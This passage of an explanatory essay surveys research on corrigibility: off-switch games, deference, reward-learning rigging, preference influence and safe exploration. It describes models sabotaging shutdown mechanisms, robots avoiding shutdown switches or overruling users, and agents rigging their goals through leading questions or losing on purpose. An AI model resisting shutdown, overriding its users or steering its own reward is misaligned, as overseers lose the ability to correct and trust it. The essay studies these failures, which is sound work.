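Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether U is positive or negative. Deferring then yields 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e, or 7 − 13e. This beats acting at once only if e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so it is still better to consult a person who is wrong 45% of the time.

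The picture changes as the robot grows more confident. With the same gain of 10 and loss of 20:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who never errs | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

At 50% confidence, the robot's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off, and in the other rows it is to act. The robot can tolerate the most user error where those two alternatives are nearly tied, and its tolerance falls steadily beyond that point. It therefore defers less as it learns. At 99% confidence, it is no longer worth waiting for a user who makes a mistake one time in thirty.

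Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out this kind of calculation for any beliefs the robot may hold. They let the person's error rate differ between good and bad actions, which affects the value of deferring. In the 70% case, a user who approves every proposal without reading it blocks no actions, good or bad, so deferring to this user yields 7 − 6 = 1, the same as acting alone. Deferring to a user who rejects everything yields 0.

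The original paper applies the model of human choice from the first section, in which people err less when more is at stake. With only two options, the chance of approval is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / b)),

where b is the inverse of the reliability setting β, so a larger b means a more error-prone person. With b = 5, the person wrongly rejects the +10 action 12% of the time but wrongly approves the −20 action only 2% of the time, and deferring yields about 6.06. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

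Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The positive term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U. The negative term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

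A designer might try to preserve deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, the added uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, because it was worse at judging which action to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Permitting oversight and seeking it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that their approach leads to systems with an incentive to "allow, or even seek out, human oversight". The game supports more than allowing oversight, because a robot with a positive Δ would rather show the person its plan and wait than carry it out unseen, which amounts to asking for approval.

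But in the game, asking doesn't reduce the user's payoff. If each request reduces it by c because it takes time and attention, the robot should still ask at 70% confidence when c is below 6, but at 99% confidence only when c is below 0.2. A household robot that makes hundreds of small decisions a day would soon stop asking about most of them, and its user would probably welcome that.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) added a messaging penalty to the theory. In their version, the person first sends the robot a set of choices, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these to estimate the person's tastes, then decides whether to serve a new recipe, defer, or do nothing. A robot with no uncertainty loses nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational person if messages carry no penalty, but it never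 defers if they do. They conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalize an agent for contacting them.

This advice fits requests for approval better than it fits a physical switch. A switch that the user can press at any time has almost no effect on the robot's work until they press it, so even a confident robot has little reason to remove it if the user rarely errs. However, the switch is useful only if the user is watching and understands what the robot is about to do. A request for approval gives the user that information, which is much of the benefit of asking for their attention.

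The game also gives the robot only one action to propose. If it could choose among several, the person's veto would make risky plans more attractive. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth +30 or −40. Its average value is −5, so a robot acting alone would never choose it. With a perfect veto, the plan is worth 15 on average, more than twice as much as the earlier proposal. Even if the person errs 10% of the time, it is worth 11.5, compared with 5.7 for the earlier one. In this sense the robot would seek out uncertain options, because it can rely on the person to stop most of the bad ones.

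Whether this is welcome depends on how accurate the estimate of the loss is. If the bad outcome is really −400, the same plan with the same 10% error rate averages −6.5. Frequent risky proposals also give the person more chances to make a mistake, and a tired reviewer's error rate may soon rise above 10%.

The game ends after one decision, so it doesn't cover an agent that seeks oversight to learn something for later decisions. A question could be worth more when decisions repeat, as the parcel example with T future deliveries showed.

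### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game assumes that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as a limitation. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn about U from them, and then decide for itself what to do.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into an objection he called the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has taken in all the evidence it expects to get, it has nothing left to learn by deferring, so it acts on its own average estimate even if people protest.

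In an example with numbers from the table, a robot is 99% confident that an action is good and thinks the user errs 5% of the time. If the user says no, the robot's confidence drops to 84% by Bayes' rule. The action still has an expected value of about 5.2, so the robot goes ahead if it is free to ignore the answer.

In the discussion under michaelcohen's post, Shah replied that he didn't find this problem very compelling, and called such a robot "aligned but not corrigible". A corrigible system accepts correction, including shutdown. If the robot considered the true reward function from the start and has read its evidence correctly, it may do better by overruling a mistaken user.

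The reply is sound for that robot, but people can't easily tell that robot from one that is equally confident and wrong. An off switch matters most when the robot is wrong, and Shah's own doubts were about whether designers could rule that case out.

### Listening without deferring

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small doubt about whether a person's answer reflects what they want can be enough to stop an agent from deferring. In the paper's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once has an expected value of 40. Deferring to Alice has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is sure to reflect what she wants, but 40.5 − 41ε if her answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob therefore books without asking once ε exceeds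 about 1.2%.

Alice's answer could mislead because the connection is bad, because she is being polite, or because she is fooling herself about what she wants. A designer could fix the connection, but not her politeness or self-deception.

This is consistent with the value-of-information theorem, which applies only if Rob can still choose freely after hearing Alice's answer. If he could, then with ε at 2% he would listen and book the hotel whatever she said, but deferring binds him to her answer. This distinction doesn't matter in the original game, where Alice is perfectly reliable and Rob would always want to do what she said.

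Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore unreliable answers when Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want. If the robot's deference depends on its starting beliefs about people, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth gives the example of a robot that is confident in its plan to stop climate change, even though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange. The robot might go ahead without asking, though people would want it to ask first.

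A robot that refuses to defer never expects the choice to make much difference. At ε = 2%, Rob expects to gain only about 0.3 by booking rather than deferring. The harm comes when the robot's estimates are wrong. If a robot is 99% confident when the evidence supports only 70%, and its user errs 5% of the time, it acts at once and earns 1 on average, whereas deferring would have earned 6.35.

Neth also questions whether real agents would always value learning, both because of the attitudes to risk discussed earlier and because agents may doubt their own reasoning. Exact Bayesian updating requires too much computation in general, so an advanced agent should give some probability to updating wrongly. However small that probability is, there are situations in which the agent expects to do better by refusing free information.

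### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

A programming error can defeat deference completely. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that can take a modest action worth 1, or a bold action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the bold action's value. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it scores the −50 case as +54. This faulty robot expects at least 2 from the bold action in either case, and takes it whatever the person recommends. The result is −50 in 5% of games. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the game averages about −1.

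Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot is unsure which case it is in and treats the person's order as evidence about that. But it values carrying on at 2 or more in both cases and being off at 0, so no order can make it stop.

Carey then considers a robot that designers have hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The person can now recommend the modest action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else, which yields 0.9 on average. However, the faulty version of the robot avoids the place where it would receive the order if it can. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing is also fragile, because the robot will avoid the switch if doing so brings the slightest benefit.

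The theorem about off switches fails here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward function are correct. As Carey argues, a shutdown button is for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the whole reward function being correct. He favors a design that depends only on one small, verified part working.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a milder error, in which the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In the paper's setup, a person gives a series of orders, some of them bad. The robot uses the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then decides whether to follow the next one. If its model is right, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only orders that are actually best.

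In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but eventually did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who isn't sure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

A delivery robot shows how a missing feature leads to disobedience. Suppose the robot scores routes only by a weighted sum of length and travel time. There are three routes, and one lies exactly halfway between the others on both measures. The user orders the middle route because the parcel contains glass and the other two routes have cobblestones. No choice of weights makes the middle route the best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes another route.

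The robot can also use such orders to detect that its model is incomplete. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether a simple estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. When the model is complete, the estimate nearly always does. If the estimate often doesn't, the robot takes this as a sign that a feature may be missing and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

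This test is useful for one kind of error, but Carey warns that a system protected against some mistakes in its model will still resist correction when the model contains others. A robot that can detect a missing feature could also ask the user why they chose the middle route, which Milli and colleagues' robot does not do. It still could not represent the answer unless someone gave it a way to represent cobblestones.

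### When the person can't rank the options

An agent also defers less to a person who has no clear preference but has to give one anyway. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that developers commonly train language models on forced choices between two answers, with no option to say that the two can't be compared. Someone who can't rank the answers may pick one today and the other next week, which the system interprets as unreliability.

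In the off-switch game, an agent has less reason to defer to an unreliable person. The agent may mistake indecision for unreliability, so a user who is thoughtfully torn between two goods may have less say over what it does than a user with simple tastes. Letting people answer "neither" avoids this mistake but gives the agent a less complete guide to what to do. In their earlier signaling-game paper, Benavoli and colleagues proved that the main result still holds when people can report that two options are too close to call. If people's judgment is limited, the agent will defer only if it is uncertain about their preferences, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

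They also simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred, while robots that kept a range of possible tastes sometimes deferred. Rough and more exact ways of computing the range led to similar decisions, so an agent apparently needs only an approximate record of its own doubt.

For shutdown itself, the later paper proposes a stricter rule that gives the instruction to shut down absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. The agent then no longer uses the calculation that Neth and Carey criticize to decide whether to shut down. But it must still learn this priority, which Benavoli and colleagues say is hard to do from data about people's preferences.

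### Too sure to correct in time

A robot may be willing to learn from a person and still learn too slowly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns building one of two block shapes. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The person adds the third block and the robot adds the fourth. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

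The robot starts 70% confident that the person wants B, but the person wants A and places a block at the side. A person building A would always start with the side block. A person building B could start with either block, so the robot expects the side block from them half the time. Its belief in A rises from 30% to 46%. That is still less than half, so the robot puts the last block on top and finishes the wrong shape. Starting with the top block wouldn't have helped the person, because it would have made A impossible.

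If b is the robot's initial belief in A, its belief in A after the side block can't exceed 2b / (1 + b). Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds probability on the wrong shape B, no move by the person can stop it from building B. Making the person more reliable doesn't help, because even a perfect builder of B might have started at the side.

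Their remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chose the move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have made this clear by starting at the top, so the robot takes a side block to mean A. Each shape now has its own signal, and the person loses nothing by signaling. In games with this property, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies. The person can steer the robot to either shape, whatever it believed beforehand.

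This works well if people do signal. If they build as if they were alone, the new robot can do worse than the original. Suppose 95% of users want B, the robot knows this, and those users start at the side half the time. The original robot always builds B and is wrong in 5% of games. The new one mistakes every side block for a signal and is wrong in about 48%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the new robot is still more responsive to people's cues, which gives users more control if they understand it. Its behavior will puzzle users who don't.

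Neither robot can ask which shape the person wants. In the paper's scoring, a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. After the side block, the original robot's best guess averages about 1.08 for the two blocks together, and a truthful answer would raise this to 2. A question would therefore be worth 0.92 at this point, when the person has no other way to correct the robot. If the robot had begun 95% confident of B, a question would be worth only 0.19, so the robot would not ask if asking lowered the score by more than that, even if it was wrong about B.

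### Learning the game by playing it

All these results concern players who reason from known probabilities. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who must learn to work together. The game lasts T rounds, and the person's preference may change between rounds. In each round, the person takes an action, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. Both then see the reward.

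They measure performance by regret, the gap between the reward the two players earned and what the best fixed pair of strategies for the whole sequence of preferences would have earned. Their algorithms guarantee about 63% of that best fixed pair's reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly like T to the power 3/4, where T is the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If the players agree on a code in advance, the shortfall grows only like the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the shortfall would be 1,000 without the code and 100 with it.

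They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% in every game of this kind unless RP = NP, a widely doubted claim in complexity theory. Particular games may be much easier.

The assistant in this model learns what the person's actions mean by trying responses and seeing what they earn, which is closer to probing than to asking. This is safe only because of how the model is set up. Rewards in every round lie between 0 and 1, and no mistake reduces what can be earned in later rounds. The assistant also sees the true reward each time, whereas the parcel robot with the polite user is never told that it chose the wrong address. The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too. When preferences can change in response to what the assistant does, the paper shows fundamental limits on what it can learn.

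### Whether trained systems reason this way

The theory describes an agent that keeps a set of possible reward functions and narrows it down by watching people. Developers don't build language models this way. Training searches for a network that behaves well on the training examples, and many different networks would. Some might keep track of their uncertainty about what people want, while others might only have learned to sound deferential in familiar situations. Using an assistance game as the training objective doesn't determine which kind of network training produces, although large-scale training on such games can show how the resulting systems behave.

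Benavoli and colleagues cite a direct test of whether language models accept shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that are supposed to override the user's.

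## When asking changes the answer

An assistance game assumes that the person's wishes already exist and that their answers reveal them. Designers may instead let the answers set the agent's goal while the agent is already pursuing it. The agent then has a reason to prefer some answers, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when this happens.

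Their agent produces a history h, the full list of its actions and observations. A learning process turns that history into probabilities P(R | h) over reward functions R. The agent chooses the plan π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σᵣ P(R | h) · R(h),

where the inner sum runs over the reward functions. The plan affects both what happens and which reward function scores it. The agent can therefore raise V by doing better under one reward function or by steering toward a more generous one.

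A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of plan can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. If that average is the same for every plan, the process is unriggable. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that lie outside the agent's control:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where μ runs over the ways the world might be. The agent's actions can then change what it knows about μ, but not which reward function belongs to each μ.

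### Choosing which parent to ask

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The banker goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor goal yields 1, because success as a banker is easier. Whether the child can rig the result depends on what the child believes the parents will say.

| The child's belief | Type of process | Effect of choosing a parent |
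|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | The average stays the same, but the choice decides the career if the parents disagree |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

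With the first two beliefs, the child expects 5.5 from asking either parent. With the third, asking the mother yields 10 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother and learns nothing.

No fixed fact can explain the child's learning under the second belief, even though that belief looks harmless. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career has to be banker if the child asks the mother and doctor if the child asks the father.

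A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss under every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The banker goal now gives 9 for asking her and 10 for asking the father, and the doctor goal gives 0 and 1. Asking the father scores higher under both goals, but the child still asks the mother, because her answer leads to the banker goal and a reward of 9, while the father's leads to the doctor goal and a reward of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best plan under an unriggable process never accepts a loss under every goal. For any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions produces such a loss.

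### Reversing a goal without rigging it

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss determines which side an agent plays in a chess game. Normally, heads means it plays white and earns 1 if white wins, and tails means it plays black and earns 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two goals without swapping the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent chooses to swap, because it then earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

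The theorem linking the two properties has an easy half and a surprising half. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function after every complete history, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. For the child with the second belief, the construction assigns these goals:

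- If both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.
- If both would say "doctor", the weights are the other way round.
- If they disagree, each reward counts half.

Hearing "banker" from either parent leaves two equally likely worlds, and their goals average out to exactly the banker reward.

The new process has the same best plan as the old one, so rewriting the chess example this way would not stop the agent from losing on purpose. Designers therefore need a goal that depends on fixed facts, and those facts must be the ones people care about.

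### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues offer a fix that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximize whatever reward someone will write on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If they instead specify the reward that person would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a note, because its own note is not evidence of what the person would have written.

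In general, the designers choose a default plan. The right reward function is the one the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that plan. The agent may do something else, but the default plan still determines its goal.

Armstrong and colleagues test this in a small grid. The agent starts between a pile of money, worth 10 under the banker goal, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor goal. The father is one step away, the mother is two steps away in the other direction, and every move costs 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches and weights the two goals equally until then. The repaired agent's default plan is to walk to the mother, so the right goal is whatever she would say. The researchers trained both agents 1,000 times and scored them by the mother's answer.

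| What the agent believes | Standard agent | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but the answer is unknown | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

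In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its rules count only answers it has received, so it makes the trip to get her answer on record. In the second case, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", but as long as it doesn't ask, half of its goal is still the banker goal, so it expects 4.9 from taking the money. Christiano's robot, which took a detour to avoid feedback, had a similar reason to stay uninformed.

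The agent can predict the answers to both questions, so neither has any value of information. The repaired agent asks nothing in either case and acts on the information it has. Counting an agent's questions is therefore a poor way to judge whether it is trying to learn.

The results follow almost directly from the rules of the grid, so they show that these failures are possible, but not how common they are. The repair also depends on the default plan the designers chose. The mother's answer is correct because that plan leads to her, and the father's would have been correct if the plan had led to him.

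### An agent that picks its own evidence

An agent that looks for unclear situations has many more choices of this kind than the child does. It chooses which doubts to raise, whom to ask, when to ask, and how to word the question.

Suppose the parcel robot, which assigns a 60% probability to home delivery, also faces travel penalties of 0.1 for the trip home and 0.5 for the trip to the office. It can ask "Home or office?" or "Shall I take it home as usual?" People answer the first question correctly 90% of the time. Among those who want home delivery, 99% say yes to the second question, but so do 90% of those who want the office.

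| | "Home or office?" | "Shall I take it home as usual?" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing "home" | 58% | 95% |
| Value expected by a robot that takes the answer as its goal | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Actual average value to the user | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Chance of reaching the right address | 90% | 63% |

The robot asks the leading question because that question makes the easier goal more likely. To do this, it only has to accurately predict what people will say, and it doesn't need a concept of deception.

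Probing gives a robot even more room to influence what it learns. If it treats silence as approval, it can leave a parcel in the hallway while the user is on the phone and conclude that the user doesn't mind parcels there. Telling this robot to seek out more unclear cases would give it more opportunities to choose convenient conclusions like this one.

### What the Bayesian reply requires

One could reply that a correctly specified Bayesian learner has no reason to do any of this, because it treats an answer as evidence about a fixed wish and takes the wording of the question into account. Its confidence in home delivery rises from 60% to 93% after the answer "home" to the neutral question, but only to 62% after "yes" to the leading one. Allowing for travel, the neutral question is worth 0.13 to this robot and the leading one 0.02, so it asks the neutral one.

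The reply holds for any question, because a Bayesian learner can't plan to shift its own beliefs on average. The agent has an incentive to rig the answers when it predicts them with one model and interprets them with another. For example, it might forecast people's behavior accurately but have to follow a fixed rule that whatever they say is the goal.

Using one model for both jobs removes this incentive, but Shah's earlier worry remains. A robot that assumes people answer the leading question as reliably as the neutral one will still draw the wrong conclusion.

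The reply also assumes nobody changes the learning rule while the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is uncomfortable because being able to correct a bad learning rule later is one of the main protections people would want. Christiano's second repair has a related weakness, because a goal defined by future evidence is fixed only if the agent can't influence that evidence.

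Today's training methods don't meet these conditions. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a language model can influence the human comparisons used to train it, because people are comparing its own outputs.

Finally, the reply works only if people already have a fixed wish for their answers to describe. *Beyond expert users* (2026) proposes that agents help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. When an agent does this, part of the wish doesn't exist before the conversation.

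### When the wish really changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies people whose preferences change because of what an agent does. In one example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure at +100. If designers score the system by how Bob feels at each moment, it scores higher by influencing him whenever there are at least three steps.

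This system makes no mistake about Bob. It predicts correctly that he will approve, and he does. Better inference would not remove the incentive, because the problem lies in deciding which Bob the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide:

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards changing Bob |
| The person's at the end | Rewards changing him even in a single step |
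| The person's at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
| The person's at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Often permits little except inaction |
| The person's at the next step only | Can reward clickbait, which pays at once and disappoints later |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and the system may still move the person away from it |
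| All sets the person could come to have, each of which must find the system no worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Scoring a system by the preferences a person would have had without it is much like the counterfactual repair, and it doesn't always prevent harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants most of all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Left alone, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. A system that serves this ambition pushes him to write, and he comes to hate the life that results.

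The mathematics alone is also not enough to determine which influence is acceptable. If the conspiracy content were instead a form of exercise that Bob hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, but many people would welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

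So a question can change the person being asked. Under the last rule in the table, the agent could ask only if every version of the user would find the result at least as good as silence. That rule would probably allow the agent to mention that the office closes at three, but it might not allow the agent to ask every week whether the user really trusts the neighbor.

### How far a conversation moves people

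Recent experiments suggest that even neutral conversation can shift what people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults advised strangers on dilemmas that set personal interests against duties to others. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to support their reasoning without recommending anything. The others read a fixed AI-written summary. People who had talked to a model shifted toward personal interests by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations relative to the readers, mainly by giving more weight to achievement and power. The difference had almost vanished by the next task. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time may explain part of the shift.

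The short duration limits the harm to the person, but the effect can still distort what the agent learns. An agent that asks about someone's values right after a discussion may record different answers from one that waits until the next task. The agent partly chooses the answer by choosing when to ask, much as the child does by choosing which parent to ask.

People's opinions can change too. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people had spoken conversations about feminism with a language model. Their opinions became more favorable to feminism even when the model had no instruction to take a side. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days and found a shift in whom they preferred to talk to about personal matters.

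Leading questions have a larger effect, at least on memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. A chatbot that generated its own replies produced over three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as a written survey with misleading questions. It misled people in 36.4% of their responses. A similar distortion of people's preferences would be harder to detect, because preferences, unlike memories of a video, often have no correct answer to check against.

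Asking can also change how people judge the work that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. This group accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. Some of that increase was deserved, because the assistant used their answers. But they were also more likely to accept recommendations that broke one of the stated requirements (52% compared with 39%), and they spent less time checking.

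People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%). In one scenario, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves, respect that choice, and still miss the installation deadline. An agent that learned from acceptance alone could therefore earn more reward by asking about the parts of a task it was likely to get wrong, even if it made just as many mistakes.

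## Mistakes that cannot be undone: theorems on exploring, holding back and asking for help

If an agent leaves medicine to spoil on a hot doorstep, no later good behavior can undo the harm. Several groups of theorists have worked out what an agent can guarantee when such irreversible mistakes are possible. Their work covers unknown environments in general, where what people want is one of the things an agent may be wrong about.

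### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

Suppose each round in Heaven gives a reward of 1, each round in Hell gives 0, and the agent picks the first action with probability p. The agent loses all the reward with probability p if the first action leads to Hell, and with probability 1 − p if the second does. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so for every agent there is a world in which it loses, on average, at least half the reward it could have received. More rounds don't help, because the first choice determines the reward in all of them. One reliable answer from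 someone who knows which action leads to Heaven would remove the problem.

A standard guarantee in learning theory is that regret, the shortfall against a reference policy, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In Heaven or Hell, regret grows in step with the rounds. The standard guarantees escape this by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, which lets it try everything and make up for early losses later. The assumption takes several forms:

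- Someone returns the agent to its starting point at regular intervals.
- The agent can get from any state of the world to any other.
- The theorist compares the agent only with the best it could do from where it now stands. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally good.

Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. Such exploration is acceptable in a video game that restarts, but not in surgery or spacecraft control, unless it can be done in a simulation that captures everything that matters.

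### An agent that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that even the third, most lenient standard is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its prospects eventually approach the best available from its current position. For any event, with probability 1, such an agent either brings the event about or the event becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it never again gets a recognizable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. A person or an autopilot in that condition would have lost most ordinary abilities.

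The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it jumps off a particular ledge 50 times and then stops for good. Some possible world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but a 51st jump there brings the maximum reward forever after. The agent can't rule this world out, and to be optimal there it has to jump again. The same argument applies after any number of jumps. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 jumps and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

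The theorem needs a "No Heaven" assumption: no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching the maximum. An agent that received near-maximal reward forever would have almost nothing to gain from exploring further. In practice, all the known agents with this kind of optimality try everything even when the assumption fails. They include the agent from the discussion of expected information gain, which explores so thoroughly that it avoids settling too early but also runs into every danger within reach.

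The theorem gives no date for the destruction, so it might come long after anyone has stopped using the agent. It also applies only to agents curious enough to guarantee optimal behavior eventually in every computable world. A designer can give up that guarantee. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, if that date ever comes. An agent that starts with even odds on "never" should test the second action at the first step, because doing so raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a test at step 100 fails, the agent's probability for "never" is about 99%. Another test is then worth less than 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent should stop testing. It may then miss a real improvement. One of the paper's researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could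 fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be giving up something enormous.

### Holding back when hypotheses disagree

The alternative is conservatism, where the agent does only what its evidence clearly supports. Taylor and colleagues divide the technical problem in two. The first is inductive ambiguity identification, where a system must notice that its training examples don't settle a new case and ask a person. The tank classifier needed this ability. The second is learning conservative concepts, which exclude strange cases that technically fit a definition but not its intent.

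Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make one. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, a tiny screwdriver may pass, and tiny screwdrivers are cheap to produce. Adding more ordinary objects to the examples doesn't fix this, because a system that searches for the cheapest passing object will find odd ones that nobody thought to include. But if the system learns the narrowest possible rule, only the original 10,000 count as screwdrivers. It can't copy any of them as precisely as they were scanned, so it concludes that it can't make a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the right concept might be the set of unambiguously positive cases, in which case a method for identifying ambiguous cases could also solve this problem.

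*Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, gives a formal framework for this kind of caution, designed for learners whose exploration affects the examples they see. The framework covers the cautious design from the tank example, which answers only when all its remaining hypotheses agree and otherwise asks a person.

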